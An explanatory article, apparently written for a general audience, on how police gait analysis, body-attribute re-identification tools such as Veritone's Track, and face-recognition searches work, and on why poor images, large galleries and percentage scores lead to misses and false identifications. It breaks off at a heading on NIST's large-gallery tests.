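Courts have mostly heard gait evidence from experts, such as podiatrists, who compare two videos by eye. In *R v Otway* (2011), the Court of Appeal in England accepted that a trial judge could admit such evidence. In a 2017 guide for judges, the Royal Society and the Royal Society of Edinburgh called the supporting science extremely limited. Nobody had shown that each person's gait is unique, and there were no established error rates or reliable figures for how common particular features are. Without those figures, an expert who notes that the man in each video turns out his left foot can't say how many other men do the same.

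Practitioners reply that they offer gait only to support other evidence and do not claim to identify a person by gait alone. That is a reasonable limit, but a jury still doesn't know how much support a match provides. The software scores above can't be used to estimate this, because they measure a different method.

### Police tools that avoid the face

*How a new type of AI is helping police skirt facial recognition* (MIT Technology Review, 2025) describes Track, a tool that the American video-analysis company Veritone sells to police. The user specifies body size, gender, hair, clothing, shoes or accessories, and Track finds people who fit. It can then assemble a timeline of one person's movements across cameras. Agencies can add footage from body-worn cameras, drones, YouTube and members of the public. At the time of the article, Track worked only on recorded video, and Veritone's chief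 executive, Ryan Steelberg, expected a live version within a year.

Track had 400 customers, including police departments and universities, and federal prosecutors had used it in criminal investigations since August 2024. Steelberg said the company had set out to help identify criminals where the law forbids tracking faces, and that Track also works when a face is hidden. Jon Gacek, who runs Veritone's public-sector business, called it a "culling tool" for finding the important parts of long recordings.

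Veritone showed the magazine the tool working on footage ranging from subway stations to the January 6, 2021 riot. The demonstration does not show how often the tool follows the wrong person, and the article reports no error rate. NIST's video evaluation does not cover this kind of tool. The academic benchmarks are a rough guide to the difficulties, but they were run on other software.

Even if Track made no mistakes, it would still worry civil-liberties lawyers. Nathan Wessler of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) told the magazine that police might now search video that didn't interest them before, because they no longer need a clear face. Someone who wears the same boots, coat and backpack all winter would be nearly as easy to follow as they would be with face recognition.

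### Laws written for faces

The United States has no federal law on facial recognition, but at least a dozen states limit its use, according to Marketplace's *Police use new AI tool that can identify someone without facial features* (2025). These laws often refer to "biometric data", which usually means lasting physical characteristics such as faces, fingerprints and gait, and does not include clothes or bags. The Marshall Project (2025) concludes that Track therefore falls outside most of these laws. MIT Technology Review could not establish whether police were using it in places that ban facial recognition.

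The exemption is less clear than Veritone's marketing suggests. The company advertises that Track works "without using biometric data", yet Gacek told StateScoop (2024) that it relies on attributes such as height. A person cannot change their height the way they can change a coat, and Wessler makes the same point about body size. A Veritone spokesperson said that the software uses skin tone to tell people apart, although users cannot search by it. A court could decide that some of these attributes are biometric, depending on how local law defines the word. The case for exemption would be weaker for software that recognises gait than for software that looks for a red rucksack.

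### What a match can support

A re-identification match is a good reason to look at more video. If the software finds a possible match for the thief at the bus stop, officers can request that camera's recording before the system overwrites it. They can check whether the person is carrying the same bag, and follow them to a place where they show their face, pay by card or meet someone. The times also have to fit. If the thief left the shop at 14:05 and the match is from a station 900 metres away at 14:09, the person must have averaged 13.5 kilometres an hour, which is running speed. If the person in the match is strolling through the entrance, either it is the wrong person or the camera's clock is wrong.

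Long routes need more care because each added match is another chance for error. If each of three successive matches has a 90% chance of being right, and the errors are independent, the chance that the whole route is right is about 73%. An early mistake is especially harmful because the investigator may use the wrong person's picture as the next query and get very good matches to that person.

Even a strong match is weak evidence of identity when cameras have recorded many people. With the face unusable, FarSight accepted 65.0% of pairs that showed the same person and one in a thousand pairs that showed different people. If a system with these error rates compared the thief with 5,000 other people at the station, it would accept about five of them on average. If the thief was there too, only about one in nine of the people it accepted would be the thief, and otherwise none would be.

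The match also cannot supply a name, since it only links one unnamed figure to another. The name has to come from elsewhere, such as a bank record, a witness or a face search. If the station camera has a clear view of the matched person's face, police may well submit that image as the probe for a face search. If the body match is wrong, the search may then return the name of a passer-by in a similar coat.

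## How is a face matched against a database, and what does the score mean?

Suppose the station camera captured a usable view of the perfume thief's face, and police submit a still as the probe image. The search software locates the eyes, nose and corners of the mouth, then uses these points to rotate the face and scale it to a standard size, commonly 112 × 112 pixels. A neural network converts the resulting image into an embedding, typically a list of 512 numbers. The software has already done the same with every photograph in the gallery, so the search only involves comparing lists of numbers.

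Most systems compare two embeddings, *a* and *b*, by their cosine similarity:

cosine similarity = (*a*₁*b*₁ + *a*₂*b*₂ + … + *a*₅₁₂*b*₅₁₂) / (|*a*| × |*b*|)

Here |*a*| is the length of *a*, the square root of the sum of the squares of its numbers. If each embedding is drawn as an arrow, the formula gives the cosine of the angle between the two arrows. The cosine is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. For example, if each embedding had only two numbers, (3, 4) and (4, 3) would have a similarity of 24 / (5 × 5) = 0.96, and (3, 4) and (4, −3) would have a similarity of 0. Doubling every number in one embedding doesn't change the similarity, because the arrow still points in the same direction.

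### How training separates faces

For this to work, pictures of one person must point in nearly the same direction and pictures of different people in different ones. Deng, Guo and colleagues (2018), in *ArcFace*, describe a training method that is still common. One of their training collections held 5.8 million pictures of 85,000 people, and the network had to work out which of the 85,000 each picture showed. The training program keeps a centre for each person, a list of 512 numbers that ends up pointing in roughly the average direction of that person's embeddings. The loss for one picture is:

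loss = −ln (e^(64 cos *θ*) / sum of e^(64 cos *φ*) over all the centres)

Here *θ* is the angle between the picture's embedding and the right person's centre, and *φ* is the angle between the embedding and each centre in turn, including the right one. The formula has the same form as the re-identification loss in the previous section, but uses centres in place of other pictures.

Suppose there are only two people, and a picture lies 40° from the centre for its own person and 50° from the centre for the other. The loss is about 0.0004, so training on this picture hardly adjusts the network. But ten degrees is a small margin, and a slightly worse photograph of the same person could easily be closer to the other person's centre.

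A margin loss makes the task harder during training. ArcFace adds 0.5 radians, or about 29°, to the angle between a picture and its own centre. The 40° then counts as 69°, and the loss rises to about 17.8. CosFace, a related method, subtracts a fixed amount from the cosine instead, and with a typical value of 0.35 the loss is about 14.5. The network can reduce such losses only by pulling the pictures of each person closer together and pushing different people further apart. During ArcFace training, the typical angle between a picture and its own centre falls from about 90° to about 30°.

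After training, developers discard the 85,000 centres and keep the part of the network that produces embeddings. This part can process pictures of people who were not in the training data, such as those in a police gallery, because it has learned which differences between pictures tend to separate one person from another.

### A margin that depends on image quality

A margin loss can do harm when some of the training pictures are unreadable. These pictures stay far from the right centre, and the network can reduce their high loss only by using something other than the face, such as the colour of the clothing or the resolution of the picture. *AdaFace* (Kim, Jain and Liu, 2022) is therefore designed to emphasise difficult pictures during training if they are sharp and largely disregard them if they are of poor quality.

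They needed a cheap measure of quality, and used the length of the embedding, which cosine similarity ignores. Clear pictures tend to produce longer embeddings. In a sample of 1,534 training pictures, the correlation between length and a standard quality score was 0.52, which is useful but far from exact. AdaFace converts the length to a value *q* between −1 for the poorest pictures and 1 for the clearest, relative to other recent training pictures. In the loss, it then replaces 64 cos *θ* for the right person with:

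64 × (cos(*θ* − 0.4*q*) − 0.4*q* − 0.4)

For the poorest pictures this becomes cos(*θ* + 0.4), which is ArcFace with a slightly smaller margin. At *q* = 0 it becomes cos *θ* − 0.4, as in CosFace. The formula also changes how strongly each picture affects the network, because training adjusts the network in proportion to the slope of the loss, and the margin multiplies that slope by the following factors.

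| | Easy picture (30° from its centre) | Hard picture (90° from its centre) |
|---|---|---|
| Poorest quality, *q* = −1 | 1.60 | 0.92 |
| Clearest quality, *q* = 1 | 0.25 | 0.92 |

During training, hard pictures lead to larger adjustments to the model than easy ones, whatever the margin. AdaFace increases this emphasis on hard pictures when the image is clear and reduces it when the image is poor.

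Kim and colleagues tested AdaFace on IJB-S, a collection of surveillance videos, by searching for people in a gallery with one good photograph of each. AdaFace ranked the right person first in 65.3% of searches, compared with 57.4% for ArcFace trained on the same pictures. When trained on a second collection, with fewer pictures but more than twice as many people, AdaFace scored 70.4%. An existing ArcFace network trained on that collection scored 69.3%. ArcFace did about 12 percentage points better with the second collection than with the first, while AdaFace's adaptive margin added only about one point with the second.

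AdaFace is still used, and Pangelinan and colleagues chose it for their 2026 experiments because it suits low-quality images. Newer designs also adjust the network while it is running. Dilaver (2026), in *Low-Quality Face Recognition using Center Aligned Representations and Local Margin Constraints*, adds a module whose influence depends on the image's estimated quality. Dilaver still reports a significant drop in accuracy on very noisy images.

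### Pooling the frames of a track

A track may contain dozens of pictures of the same face, and software can combine their embeddings into one before searching. The general formula is a weighted average:

pooled embedding = (*w*₁*z*₁ + *w*₂*z*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*z*ₙ) / (*w*₁ + *w*₂ + … + *w*ₙ)

Each *z* is the embedding of one frame and each *w* is its weight. Deng and colleagues gave every frame the same weight. *50 Years of Automated Face Recognition* (2025) explains that equal weighting dilutes the useful information when most frames are poor, and *FaceMoE* (2026) notes that usually only a few frames of a low-resolution video help to identify anyone. If the thief's track has one clear frame and 30 poor ones, equal weighting gives the clear frame about 3% of the total weight.

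Even when frames are weighted by quality, many poor frames can together outweigh a clear one. With a weight of 0.9 for the clear frame and 0.1 for each poor one, the clear frame still has only 23% of the total. *Cluster and Aggregate* (Kim, Jain and colleagues, 2022) addresses this by first sorting the frames into four groups. Poor frames mostly end up together in one group, which receives almost no weight however many frames it contains. On IJB-S, this raised the share of searches with the right person in first place from 69.3% with plain averaging to 71.6%. With a threshold that let 1% of non-mated searches return someone, the share of people found rose from 57.1% to 62.2%.

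*TransFIRA+* goes further and discards frames altogether. Its developers copy a finished recognition network and train the copy to predict whether the original will place a frame closer to the right person than to anyone else. A sharp face can fail this test, just as a blurred one can pass it. On long-range BRIAR video, the method was tried with two recognition networks, at a threshold that accepted one in a million pairs of different people:

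| Recognition network | Plain average of all frames | Filtered and weighted frames |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on web photographs | 8.5% of true pairs accepted | 59.8% |
| Trained on BRIAR footage | 75.0% | 88.9% |

Filtering greatly improved the first network, but it still did worse than the second network with a plain average. A police force would probably gain more from a network trained on footage like its own, if it could get one, than from clever pooling.

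Pooling also cannot recover detail that no frame contains. Averaging reduces random errors, such as speckle that differs from frame to frame. But if every frame shows the face from above and under a cap, all the embeddings are likely to be wrong in a similar way, and so is their average. Strict filtering may leave no frames to search with.

### Why there is always a first place

The software sorts the gallery by similarity to the probe image, so one image always comes first. If the person in the probe image is not in the gallery, the top result is a photograph of the stranger who most resembles the probe.

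Ranking therefore shows who in the gallery looks most like the person in the image, but not whether that person is in the gallery. The usual way to judge this is to set a threshold, or minimum score. But Pangelinan and colleagues point out that scores shift substantially with image quality and the size and make-up of the gallery. A threshold chosen with clear photographs may reject the right person in a blurred still, and an investigator who turns it off gets a full list every time, even when the person is not in the gallery.

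### The arithmetic of a large gallery

Suppose again that the threshold gives a false match rate of one in a million. If the comparisons are independent, the chance that a search of *N* images of other people returns at least one of them is:

1 − (1 − 0.000001)^*N*

For a million images this is about 63%. Florida's FACES system, which the Pinellas County Sheriff's Office runs for police across the state, held over 38.5 million arrest and driving-licence photographs in 2022. That figure comes from the *First Amended Complaint* (2026) in a lawsuit by Robert Dillon, whom police arrested after a false face match.

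| Gallery | Average number of false candidates | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 images | 0.1 | 10% |
| 1 million | 1 | 63% |
| 16.5 million (UK Police National Database) | 16.5 | almost 100% |
| 38.5 million (FACES) | 38.5 | almost 100% |

Suppose half of all FACES searches are for people in the gallery, and the software returns the right person in 90% of those. An average search would then return 0.45 correct candidates and about 38 false ones. Only about 1% of candidates would be correct, so a correct one would be hard to pick out. To reduce the false candidates to an average of one per hundred searches, the operator would need a threshold with a false match rate of about one in four billion. Many correct matches from poor stills would score below that threshold.

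Real comparisons are not independent, which changes the table's figures for the chance of at least one false candidate but not its averages. One person may have several photographs in the gallery, so a probe that resembles one of them probably resembles the others. Some probes also score highly against far more people than others do. Suppose one probe in ten has a false match rate of 5.5 in a million and the rest have a rate of 0.5 in a million. The overall rate is still one in a million, and a search of a million images still returns one false candidate on average. But the chance of at least one falls from 63% to 45%, because the false candidates are concentrated in fewer searches. An investigator searching with one of the high-rate probes gets 5.5 false candidates on average.

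### Closer lookalikes

A larger gallery also tends to raise the score of the best false candidate. Suppose the similarity scores between a probe and strangers follow a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.1. The highest-scoring stranger would typically score about 0.37 in a gallery of 10,000, 0.48 in one of a million and 0.54 in one of 38.5 million. If blur has reduced the thief's score against his own custody photograph to 0.5, he would probably rank first in the gallery of a million but behind a stranger in the largest one. False candidates may score even higher in real galleries, which also contain brothers, cousins and twins.

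Pangelinan and colleagues found that gallery size matters even when galleries are small. They searched with ten networks that differed only in the random values they started training with, and checked whether all ten ranked the same person first. With faces shrunk to 18 pixels, all ten agreed in 91.4% of mated searches when the gallery held 2,500 people, and in 84.3% when it held 12,500. The researchers explain that a lookalike is less likely to outrank the right person in a small gallery.

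In the same experiment, when the probe was a sharp mugshot of someone who was not in the gallery, all ten networks returned the same wrong person in about 6% to 8% of searches, so the false matches were not purely random. Some of this agreement may come from the networks' shared design and training pictures. Still, a second search with similar software only weakly confirms the first, particularly in a gallery thousands of times larger than the one tested.

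### What a "93% match" means

Some products display the similarity score as a percentage, which looks like a probability. The Dillon complaint argues that an officer who receives a score of, for example, 93% has no way to know what it means in terms of probability. The complaint is one side's case, but this point is consistent with how the software works.

The percentage depends on the scale a product uses to display the score. One product could show a cosine similarity of 0.5 as 50%, while another that maps the range from −1 to 1 onto a scale from 0 to 100 would show 75%. Others use a scale up to 1,000. All of them would rank the candidates in the same order.

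A candidate list also shows why the percentages cannot be probabilities of identity. Suppose three different people on the list have scores of 93%, 92% and 91%. At most one of them can be the thief, so their probabilities cannot total more than 100%, but the scores total 276%. If the thief is not in the gallery, the correct probability is zero for all three. The software calculates each score from two pictures alone, without data on who is missing from the gallery, who was in town that day or how many other people look similar.

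### The likelihood ratio

Forensic scientists use a number that does have a defined meaning. The likelihood ratio (LR) compares how probable the observed score is under two competing explanations:

LR = probability of this score if the images show the same person / probability of this score if they show different people

Geradts (2026) writes in *Demographic bias and likelihood-ratio calibration in forensic face comparison* that a likelihood ratio (LR) of 1,000 should mean that the score is 1,000 times more probable if the images show the same person than if they show different people. The probability that they show the same person also depends on the odds before the comparison, which are multiplied by the LR to give the odds after it.

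The probability that a particular man is the thief depends on the other evidence as well as the likelihood ratio (LR) from the face comparison. Suppose the thief could be any of a million people, all equally likely. The odds that this man is the thief are 1 to 999,999, and an LR of 1,000 raises them to about 1 to 1,000, a probability of 0.1%. If alibis and till receipts have narrowed the field to ten people, the odds start at 1 to 9, and the same LR raises them to about 111 to 1, a probability of 99%.

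### Turning a score into a ratio

To calculate an LR, a laboratory runs the face software on many pairs of pictures, some known to show the same person and others known to show different people, and compares how often each kind of pair produces a given score. Suppose that, in stills like the one from the station, 5% of same-person pairs and 0.05% of different-person pairs score close to 0.4. A score of 0.4 then has an LR of 5 / 0.05 = 100. If the stills were so blurred that 0.5% of different-person pairs scored close to 0.4, and the same-person rate stayed at 5%, the same score would have an LR of only 10.

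Counting pairs works badly for rare scores, so laboratories usually fit a smooth curve by logistic regression, a standard statistical method. Geradts also limits the results so that the system does not report an LR more extreme than its data can support. This process is called calibration. It requires a substantial amount of data that resemble the case in image quality and demographic group, according to *3D Face Reconstruction* (2023). A calibration based on passport photographs is therefore unreliable for a dark still from a shop's ceiling camera.

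An ordinary similarity score also leaves out typicality, which is how common a face's features are. Two pictures of an ordinary face can be as similar as two pictures of an unusual one, but the unusual pair is better evidence that both pictures show the same person, because fewer strangers share those features. *Improving the evidential value of low quality face images with aggregation* proposes pooling the embeddings of several poor images, then calculating an LR that accounts for both similarity and typicality.

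Researchers test a calibrated system with the log-likelihood-ratio cost, or Cllr. Each same-person pair receives a penalty of log₂(1 + 1/LR) and each different-person pair a penalty of log₂(1 + LR). The Cllr is the average of the mean penalties for the two groups. A perfect system has a Cllr of 0. A system that always reports an LR of 1, and so provides no information, has a Cllr of 1, and a system with a Cllr above 1 is worse than no system. Confident errors receive large penalties. For example, an LR of 100 has a penalty of 0.01 if the images show the same person and 6.66 if they do not.

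### Ratios from poor images

Results for surveillance images range from excellent to almost useless. *Improved likelihood ratios for face recognition in surveillance video* (Macarulla Rodriguez, Geradts and colleagues, 2024) used a 2015 test for forensic laboratories, with 17 comparisons between mugshots and CCTV video. Human experts had a Cllr of about 0.45. ArcFace scored close to 1, so its likelihood ratios were almost worthless on this footage, and another network, FaceNet, scored 0.8. QMagFace, which takes image quality into account, scored 0.26 when the researchers weighted frames by quality, and 0.13 when they paired reference pictures with the video frames that shared the most attributes with them, such as head angle and expression. The researchers tried several methods on only 17 comparisons, so the 0.13 probably makes the method look better than it is.

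Geradts ran a much larger test, with computer-generated pictures of 4,991 invented people and eight recognition systems. The Cllr was between 0.12 and 0.20 for simulated CCTV stills and between 0.35 and 0.50 for simulated video. One common calibration for all video turned out to be a large part of the problem. When Geradts included the quality of both images in the calibration, the Cllr of an AdaFace system on video fell from 0.44 to 0.26. The reason is that a middling score from a poor frame and the same score from a clear one are different evidence, and a common calibration gives them the same LR. (It also overstates the evidence against people from some ethnic groups, and taking quality into account did not correct this.)

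Invented faces are easier to obtain than real ones but less trustworthy, so Geradts also used real surveillance pictures of 130 people. Calibrating on the invented faces gave a Cllr of 0.020, almost as good as the 0.018 from calibrating on the real pictures. For the most distant camera, at 4.2 metres, the figures were 0.075 and 0.070. This is encouraging for laboratories that lack suitable data, but Geradts chose the combination of methods after comparing several and says it needs confirmation on other footage.

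Lookalikes remain a problem even with calibration. Among pairs of invented people designed to look alike, 74% to 84% received an LR above 1, which wrongly favours the view that they are the same person, and 7% to 9% received an LR above 100. Test results can also leave out the worst images. At its default setting, a commercial system used in forensic work found no face in 22% of Geradts's pictures, mostly small faces from CCTV and video. A laboratory that tested only the remaining pictures would get better figures but would learn little about its hardest cases.

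### What forensic bodies accept

A raw similarity score is "not forensically meaningful" on its own, according to Geradts, van Lierop and Kombrink (2026) in *Interpol review of forensic image and video analysis, 2022-2025*. They report that the European Network of Forensic Science Institutes (ENFSI) and an international standard, ISO 21043, strongly recommend the likelihood-ratio framework. A laboratory can apply this framework without face-recognition software. An examiner can compare the images by eye and state in words how strongly the findings support one explanation over the other.

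ENFSI and the Facial Identification Scientific Working Group (FISWG), which writes guidelines for examiners, both recommend comparing faces by eye using morphological analysis, as *Do evaluative statements in facial identification overstate the strength of the evidence?* explains. A trained examiner compares the shape and position of features such as the nose and ears, along with scars and other marks. FISWG has also published principles for the responsible use of facial recognition and a guideline for comparing two images.

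In the United States, the Organization of Scientific Area Committees for Forensic Science (OSAC) keeps a public registry of approved standards, which is increasingly used as a benchmark for laboratories and expert witnesses. Geradts and colleagues attribute the recommendation to use likelihood ratios to ENFSI and ISO, not to OSAC or FISWG. Neither the registry nor this recommendation amounts to approval of a search program's percentage score as evidence of identity.

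Most police searches produce no likelihood ratio, partly because police treat the result as a lead, and a ranked list is enough for that. Calibrating the scores would also be difficult. Few collections contain CCTV-quality pictures of many people with known identities, and European data-protection law makes it hard to create new ones. A laboratory would have to check the calibration again whenever the supplier changed the software, and a new probe image might be darker or taken from a steeper angle than any image in the calibration data.

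Laboratories usually calibrate an LR for a comparison between two images, such as a CCTV still and a photograph of someone police already suspect for other reasons. A search instead picks out the highest scores from millions of comparisons. Even a well-calibrated system may give a stranger an LR of 1,000 or more in up to one comparison in 1,000. In a gallery the size of FACES, that could be as many as 38,500 photographs.

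## How much does poor image quality raise the error rate?

Poor image quality can make a face search miss the right person or propose a wrong one, and which error occurs depends largely on the threshold. Suppose the gallery includes the perfume thief's custody photograph. A sharp still scores 0.70 against that photograph and 0.35 against the closest stranger's. With a threshold of 0.50, the search returns only the thief. A blurred still has less of the detail that distinguishes the thief's face, so the thief's score might drop to 0.40 while the closest stranger's stays at about 0.35. Both scores are then below the threshold, so the search returns nobody.

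If an operator lowers the threshold to 0.33, the system returns both the thief and the stranger as matches, or only the stranger if the thief isn't in the gallery. Poor images therefore mostly cause misses when the threshold is left unchanged. False identifications rise when someone lowers the threshold or reads a ranked list without one.

Either way, the damage can be large. *Impact of Blur and Resolution on Demographic Disparities in 1-to-Many Facial Identification* (Bhatta, Pangelinan and King, 2023) showed that accuracy can collapse when police-style searches compare surveillance-quality probe images with a gallery of identity photographs. A larger 2026 experiment shows how much of the damage takes each form.

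### Blurring and shrinking good photographs

A real CCTV still may be blurred, dark and tilted at once, which makes it hard to tell how much each defect contributes to errors. Pangelinan and colleagues therefore started with good mugshots and degraded them in controlled ways. The mugshots came from the MORPH research collection and showed 12,926 Black men facing the camera in even light. For 2,123 of the men, the most recent photograph was the probe image. The researchers searched for these men both with their older photographs in the gallery (a mated search) and without them (a non-mated search).

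Each probe had four versions: the original, a moderately blurred copy, and copies shrunk to 18 × 18 or 14 × 14 pixels and then enlarged again. At 14 pixels, the eyes are only about 5 pixels apart. Four of the nine galleries held all 12,926 men, with one to four photographs of each, and the other five held between 2,500 and 12,500 men, with two photographs of each. Ten AdaFace networks, trained separately from different random starting values, ran the searches in all 36 scenarios, one for each combination of gallery and image quality.

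A search counts as accepted if its top candidate scores above a threshold. The researchers set the threshold at 0.495, where sharp probes produced equal rates of wrongly rejected mated searches and wrongly accepted non-mated ones, and used it for every scenario. For comparison, they also calculated the best threshold for each scenario, which no police force could do because it requires knowing beforehand which suspects are in the gallery. The table gives the results for the gallery with two photographs of each of the 12,926 men.

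| Probe image | Fixed threshold: mated searches accepted | Fixed threshold: non-mated searches accepted | Adjusted threshold | Adjusted: mated searches accepted | Adjusted: non-mated searches accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 99.8% | 0.2% | 0.495 | 99.8% | 0.2% |
| Blurred | 33.0% | 0.0% | 0.368 | 91.1% | 9.0% |
| 18 × 18 pixels | 33.0% | 0.0% | 0.373 | 89.5% | 10.8% |
| 14 × 14 pixels | 0.9% | 0.0% | 0.322 | 64.4% | 34.9% |

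With the fixed threshold, almost all the errors caused by poor quality were misses. Across the nine galleries, the share of enrolled men found fell to between 23% and 45% for moderately degraded probes, and to between 0.6% and 1.7% for the 14-pixel ones. Near-total failure occurred only with the smallest faces. The share found dropped from one in three for 18-pixel faces to one in a hundred for 14-pixel faces, even though the smaller faces have only about 40% fewer pixels.

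The cause of the lost detail mattered much less than the amount. Moderate blur and shrinking to 18 pixels gave nearly identical results.

Adjusting the threshold recovered most of the missed men but also produced false matches. With 14-pixel probes, about a third of the searches for men who were not in the gallery now returned a candidate. When a 14-pixel search for a man who was in the gallery returned a candidate at the adjusted threshold, the top candidate was the right man in only 66% to 84% of cases across the nine galleries.

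A stricter threshold involves the same trade-off. For the gallery with one photograph of each man, the researchers also tried the threshold that gave the highest overall accuracy for 14-pixel probes. It cut the share of non-mated searches accepted from 38% to 17%, but it also cut the share of mated searches accepted from 63% to 48%.

### Accepting a match only when ten networks agree

Pangelinan and colleagues propose a rule that does not use the scores. All ten networks search the gallery with the same probe, and the software accepts the match only if every network ranks the same person first. If the man in the probe is enrolled, every network should rank his photograph first. If he is not, small differences in the networks' training often lead them to rank different people first.

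In the gallery with one photograph of each man, the ten networks' top matches for a sharp probe included an average of 1.0 different men when the man in the probe was enrolled and 4.3 when he was not. For 14-pixel probes, the averages were 3.6 and 5.4. The gap narrows because, once probes are shrunk this severely, the networks disagree about enrolled men too.

The rule's strictness depends on the number of networks. These are the results for the same gallery with two networks and with all ten.

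| Probe image | Two agree, mated | Two agree, non-mated | Ten agree, mated | Ten agree, non-mated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 100% | 35.2% | 99.9% | 5.7% |
| 18 × 18 pixels | 88.7% | 29.1% | 78.1% | 3.6% |
| 14 × 14 pixels | 51.9% | 24.8% | 27.7% | 1.9% |

Agreement between two networks is weak evidence of a correct identification. When searching with a sharp picture of a man who was not in the gallery, two networks ranked the same stranger first more than a third of the time. Random picks from nearly 13,000 people would almost never match, so the networks must have been responding to the same resemblance.

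Ten networks rarely all agree on the wrong person, and they do so least often with the worst images. A sharp probe image shows any resemblance to the wrong person clearly enough for all ten networks to detect, while a tiny, blurred face gives them less to agree on.

The rule's drawback is that it misses suspects. Across the nine galleries, it accepted 78% to 93% of mated searches with moderately degraded probes, but only 28% to 46% with 14-pixel probes. It correctly rejected 96% to 98% of non-mated searches with degraded probes. Its overall accuracy, the average of the two success rates, was about the same as the adjusted threshold's, but the rule needed no adjustment. Of the mated searches it accepted, 97% to 100% identified the right man.

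On sharp pictures, the rule does slightly worse than a threshold. It accepts between 6% and 8% of non-mated searches, while a well-chosen threshold accepts almost none. An investigator with a clear still therefore has little reason to prefer the rule.

With four gallery photographs of each man instead of one, the share of 14-pixel mated searches accepted rose from 27.7% to 36.9%. Bhatta and colleagues use extra photographs to check whether the top candidate really is the person in the probe. If so, that person's other gallery photographs should also rank high, whereas those of someone who merely looks similar in one picture may be scattered further down. They trained a program to tell the two patterns apart from the ranks alone. The method needs only one face-recognition network, but it can't be used on a candidate with a single photograph on file, and it worked well only with networks trained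 with the margin losses that ArcFace and its successors use.

### How likely is an accepted match to be right?

These percentages can be combined with the share of searches that are for people in the gallery to answer the investigator's question. For any rule that accepts or rejects a search, the formula is:

chance that an accepted match is right = *p* × *a* × *c* / (*p* × *a* + (1 − *p*) × *f*)

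Here *p* is the share of searches that are mated, *a* is the share of mated searches that the rule accepts, and *c* is the share of those accepted searches that name the right person. The rule also accepts a share *f* of non-mated searches, all of them wrongly. The top of the fraction counts correct matches, and the bottom counts all accepted matches.

The harshest case in the experiment was a 14-pixel probe and one photograph of each man. The agreement rule then had *a* = 0.277 and *f* = 0.019, and *c* was about 0.97. If half of all suspects are in the gallery, the chance is:

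0.5 × 0.277 × 0.97 / (0.5 × 0.277 + 0.5 × 0.019) = 0.91

If only one suspect in ten is in the gallery, the share of accepted matches that are right drops to 0.60. Out of 1,000 searches, 100 would be for enrolled people, and the rule would accept a match in about 28 of them, 27 with the right name. The other 900 would be for people not in the gallery, and the rule would accept a match in about 17. So 27 of 45 accepted matches would be right, and the police would miss 73 of the 100 suspects they could have found.

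The same formula gives these results for the other cases in that gallery. The ranges come from the share of accepted searches that named the right man, which was 66% to 84%.

| Probe and rule | Half of suspects enrolled | One in ten enrolled |
|---|---|---|
| 14 × 14 pixels, ten networks agree | 91% | 60% |
| 14 × 14 pixels, adjusted threshold | 41–53% | 10–13% |
| Original, ten networks agree | 95% | 66% |
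| Original, adjusted threshold | over 99% | 96% |

When the face is tiny and the threshold is low enough to find most enrolled suspects, an accepted match is more likely wrong than right unless well over half of suspects are in the gallery or the ranking is at its most accurate. With no threshold, the software accepts every search, so *a* and *f* are both 1. If one suspect in ten is enrolled, the top-ranked person is the suspect in at most 10% of searches, regardless of how good the network is or how sharp the picture is.

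*p* is hard to know. It should be high for offences that the same people commit repeatedly and low for a tourist's first theft. Adding driving-licence photographs to a gallery of custody photographs raises it, but also adds millions of possible lookalikes.

These percentages should be applied to police searches only with considerable caution, because the largest gallery in the experiment held about 52,000 photographs and Florida's FACES system holds more than 700 times as many. Within the range tested, larger galleries slightly reduced false agreement, because with more strangers in the gallery the networks were less likely to rank the same one first. But a gallery of tens of millions may well contain one lookalike close enough to rank first in all ten networks, and Pangelinan and colleagues name this as the main open question about their rule.

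The images were also degraded artificially. Shrinking a well-lit, face-on photograph leaves the face evenly lit and turned towards the camera, and few shoplifters appear that way in surveillance video. The ten networks shared a design and training images. Networks from different suppliers might agree less often, both on wrong matches and on the right person. In the Detroit search, for instance, neither commercial algorithm ranked Williams first, so requiring both to do so would have ruled him out as a match.

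### Faces from real cameras

Tests on images from real cameras measure how well networks cope with several defects at once, but don't separate the effect of each defect. QMUL-SurvFace, a dataset from Queen Mary University of London, consists of small face images cut from surveillance footage. In tests published with the dataset in 2018, the best network put the right person among the top 20 in only about 13% of mated searches, at a threshold that produced a false match in one non-mated search in ten. That network is long out of date, so the figure is better evidence of how difficult the images are than of how well today's software performs.

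Progress is easier to see on TinyFace, whose faces come from web photographs and average about 20 × 16 pixels. Kim and colleagues' AdaFace ranked the right person first in 72% of searches there. On the surveillance videos of IJB-S, even the improved frame pooling described earlier missed 38% of people at a threshold that limited false positives to 1% of searches for people not in the gallery. All these collections are far smaller than a national police database. *Watchlist Challenge* (2024) describes a competition that used pictures taken in rain, snow and strong sunlight, mostly of people who did not know a camera was there.

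The most encouraging results come from NIST, which tested face recognition on video in 2015 and again in 2024. *FRTE Face In Video Evaluation (FIVE) 2024* (2024) covers conditions including low resolution, compression, steep camera angles and long range. Eleven developers submitted 31 algorithms. Hom and colleagues compare the lowest miss rates from the two years on the same footage, with a threshold set to allow a fixed number of false positives.

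| Footage | Gallery size | False positives allowed | Best miss rate, 2015 | Best miss rate, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boarding gate | 48,000 | 1 | 9% | 0% |
| Luggage area | 4,800 | 1 | 45% | 0% |
| Public space, some old cameras | 4,800 | 10 | 26% | 1% |
| Sports arena | 480 | 200 | 24% | 3% |
| Concourse | 48,000 | 10 | 35% | 5% |
| Television journalism | 935 | 100 | 62% | 20% |

These are large improvements. The public-space footage, which came from a mix of professional and older cameras, is probably the closest to ordinary CCTV, and the best algorithm missed only one person in a hundred on it. Television footage remained difficult because the subjects often turn away from the camera and their gallery pictures were also taken in uncontrolled conditions.

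The test is easier than an investigation, partly because NIST counted a person as found if any part of the video produced a correct candidate above the threshold, even when the software had split the person's track into several pieces and searched with each. An investigator would have to look through all the resulting lists without knowing which was right.

The galleries were also small. The threshold allowed ten false positives in the 48 hours of concourse footage. If false positives grow in proportion to the gallery, the same threshold would produce about 3,400 with the 16.5 million images of the Police National Database. Raising the threshold to get back to ten would cause more misses.

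Distance still limits face recognition. In a test with cooperative people, long lenses and a gallery of 48,000, the algorithms could still recognise faces at 300 metres through turbulent air, but accuracy fell significantly at 650 metres and beyond.

### NIST's searches of millions of photographs

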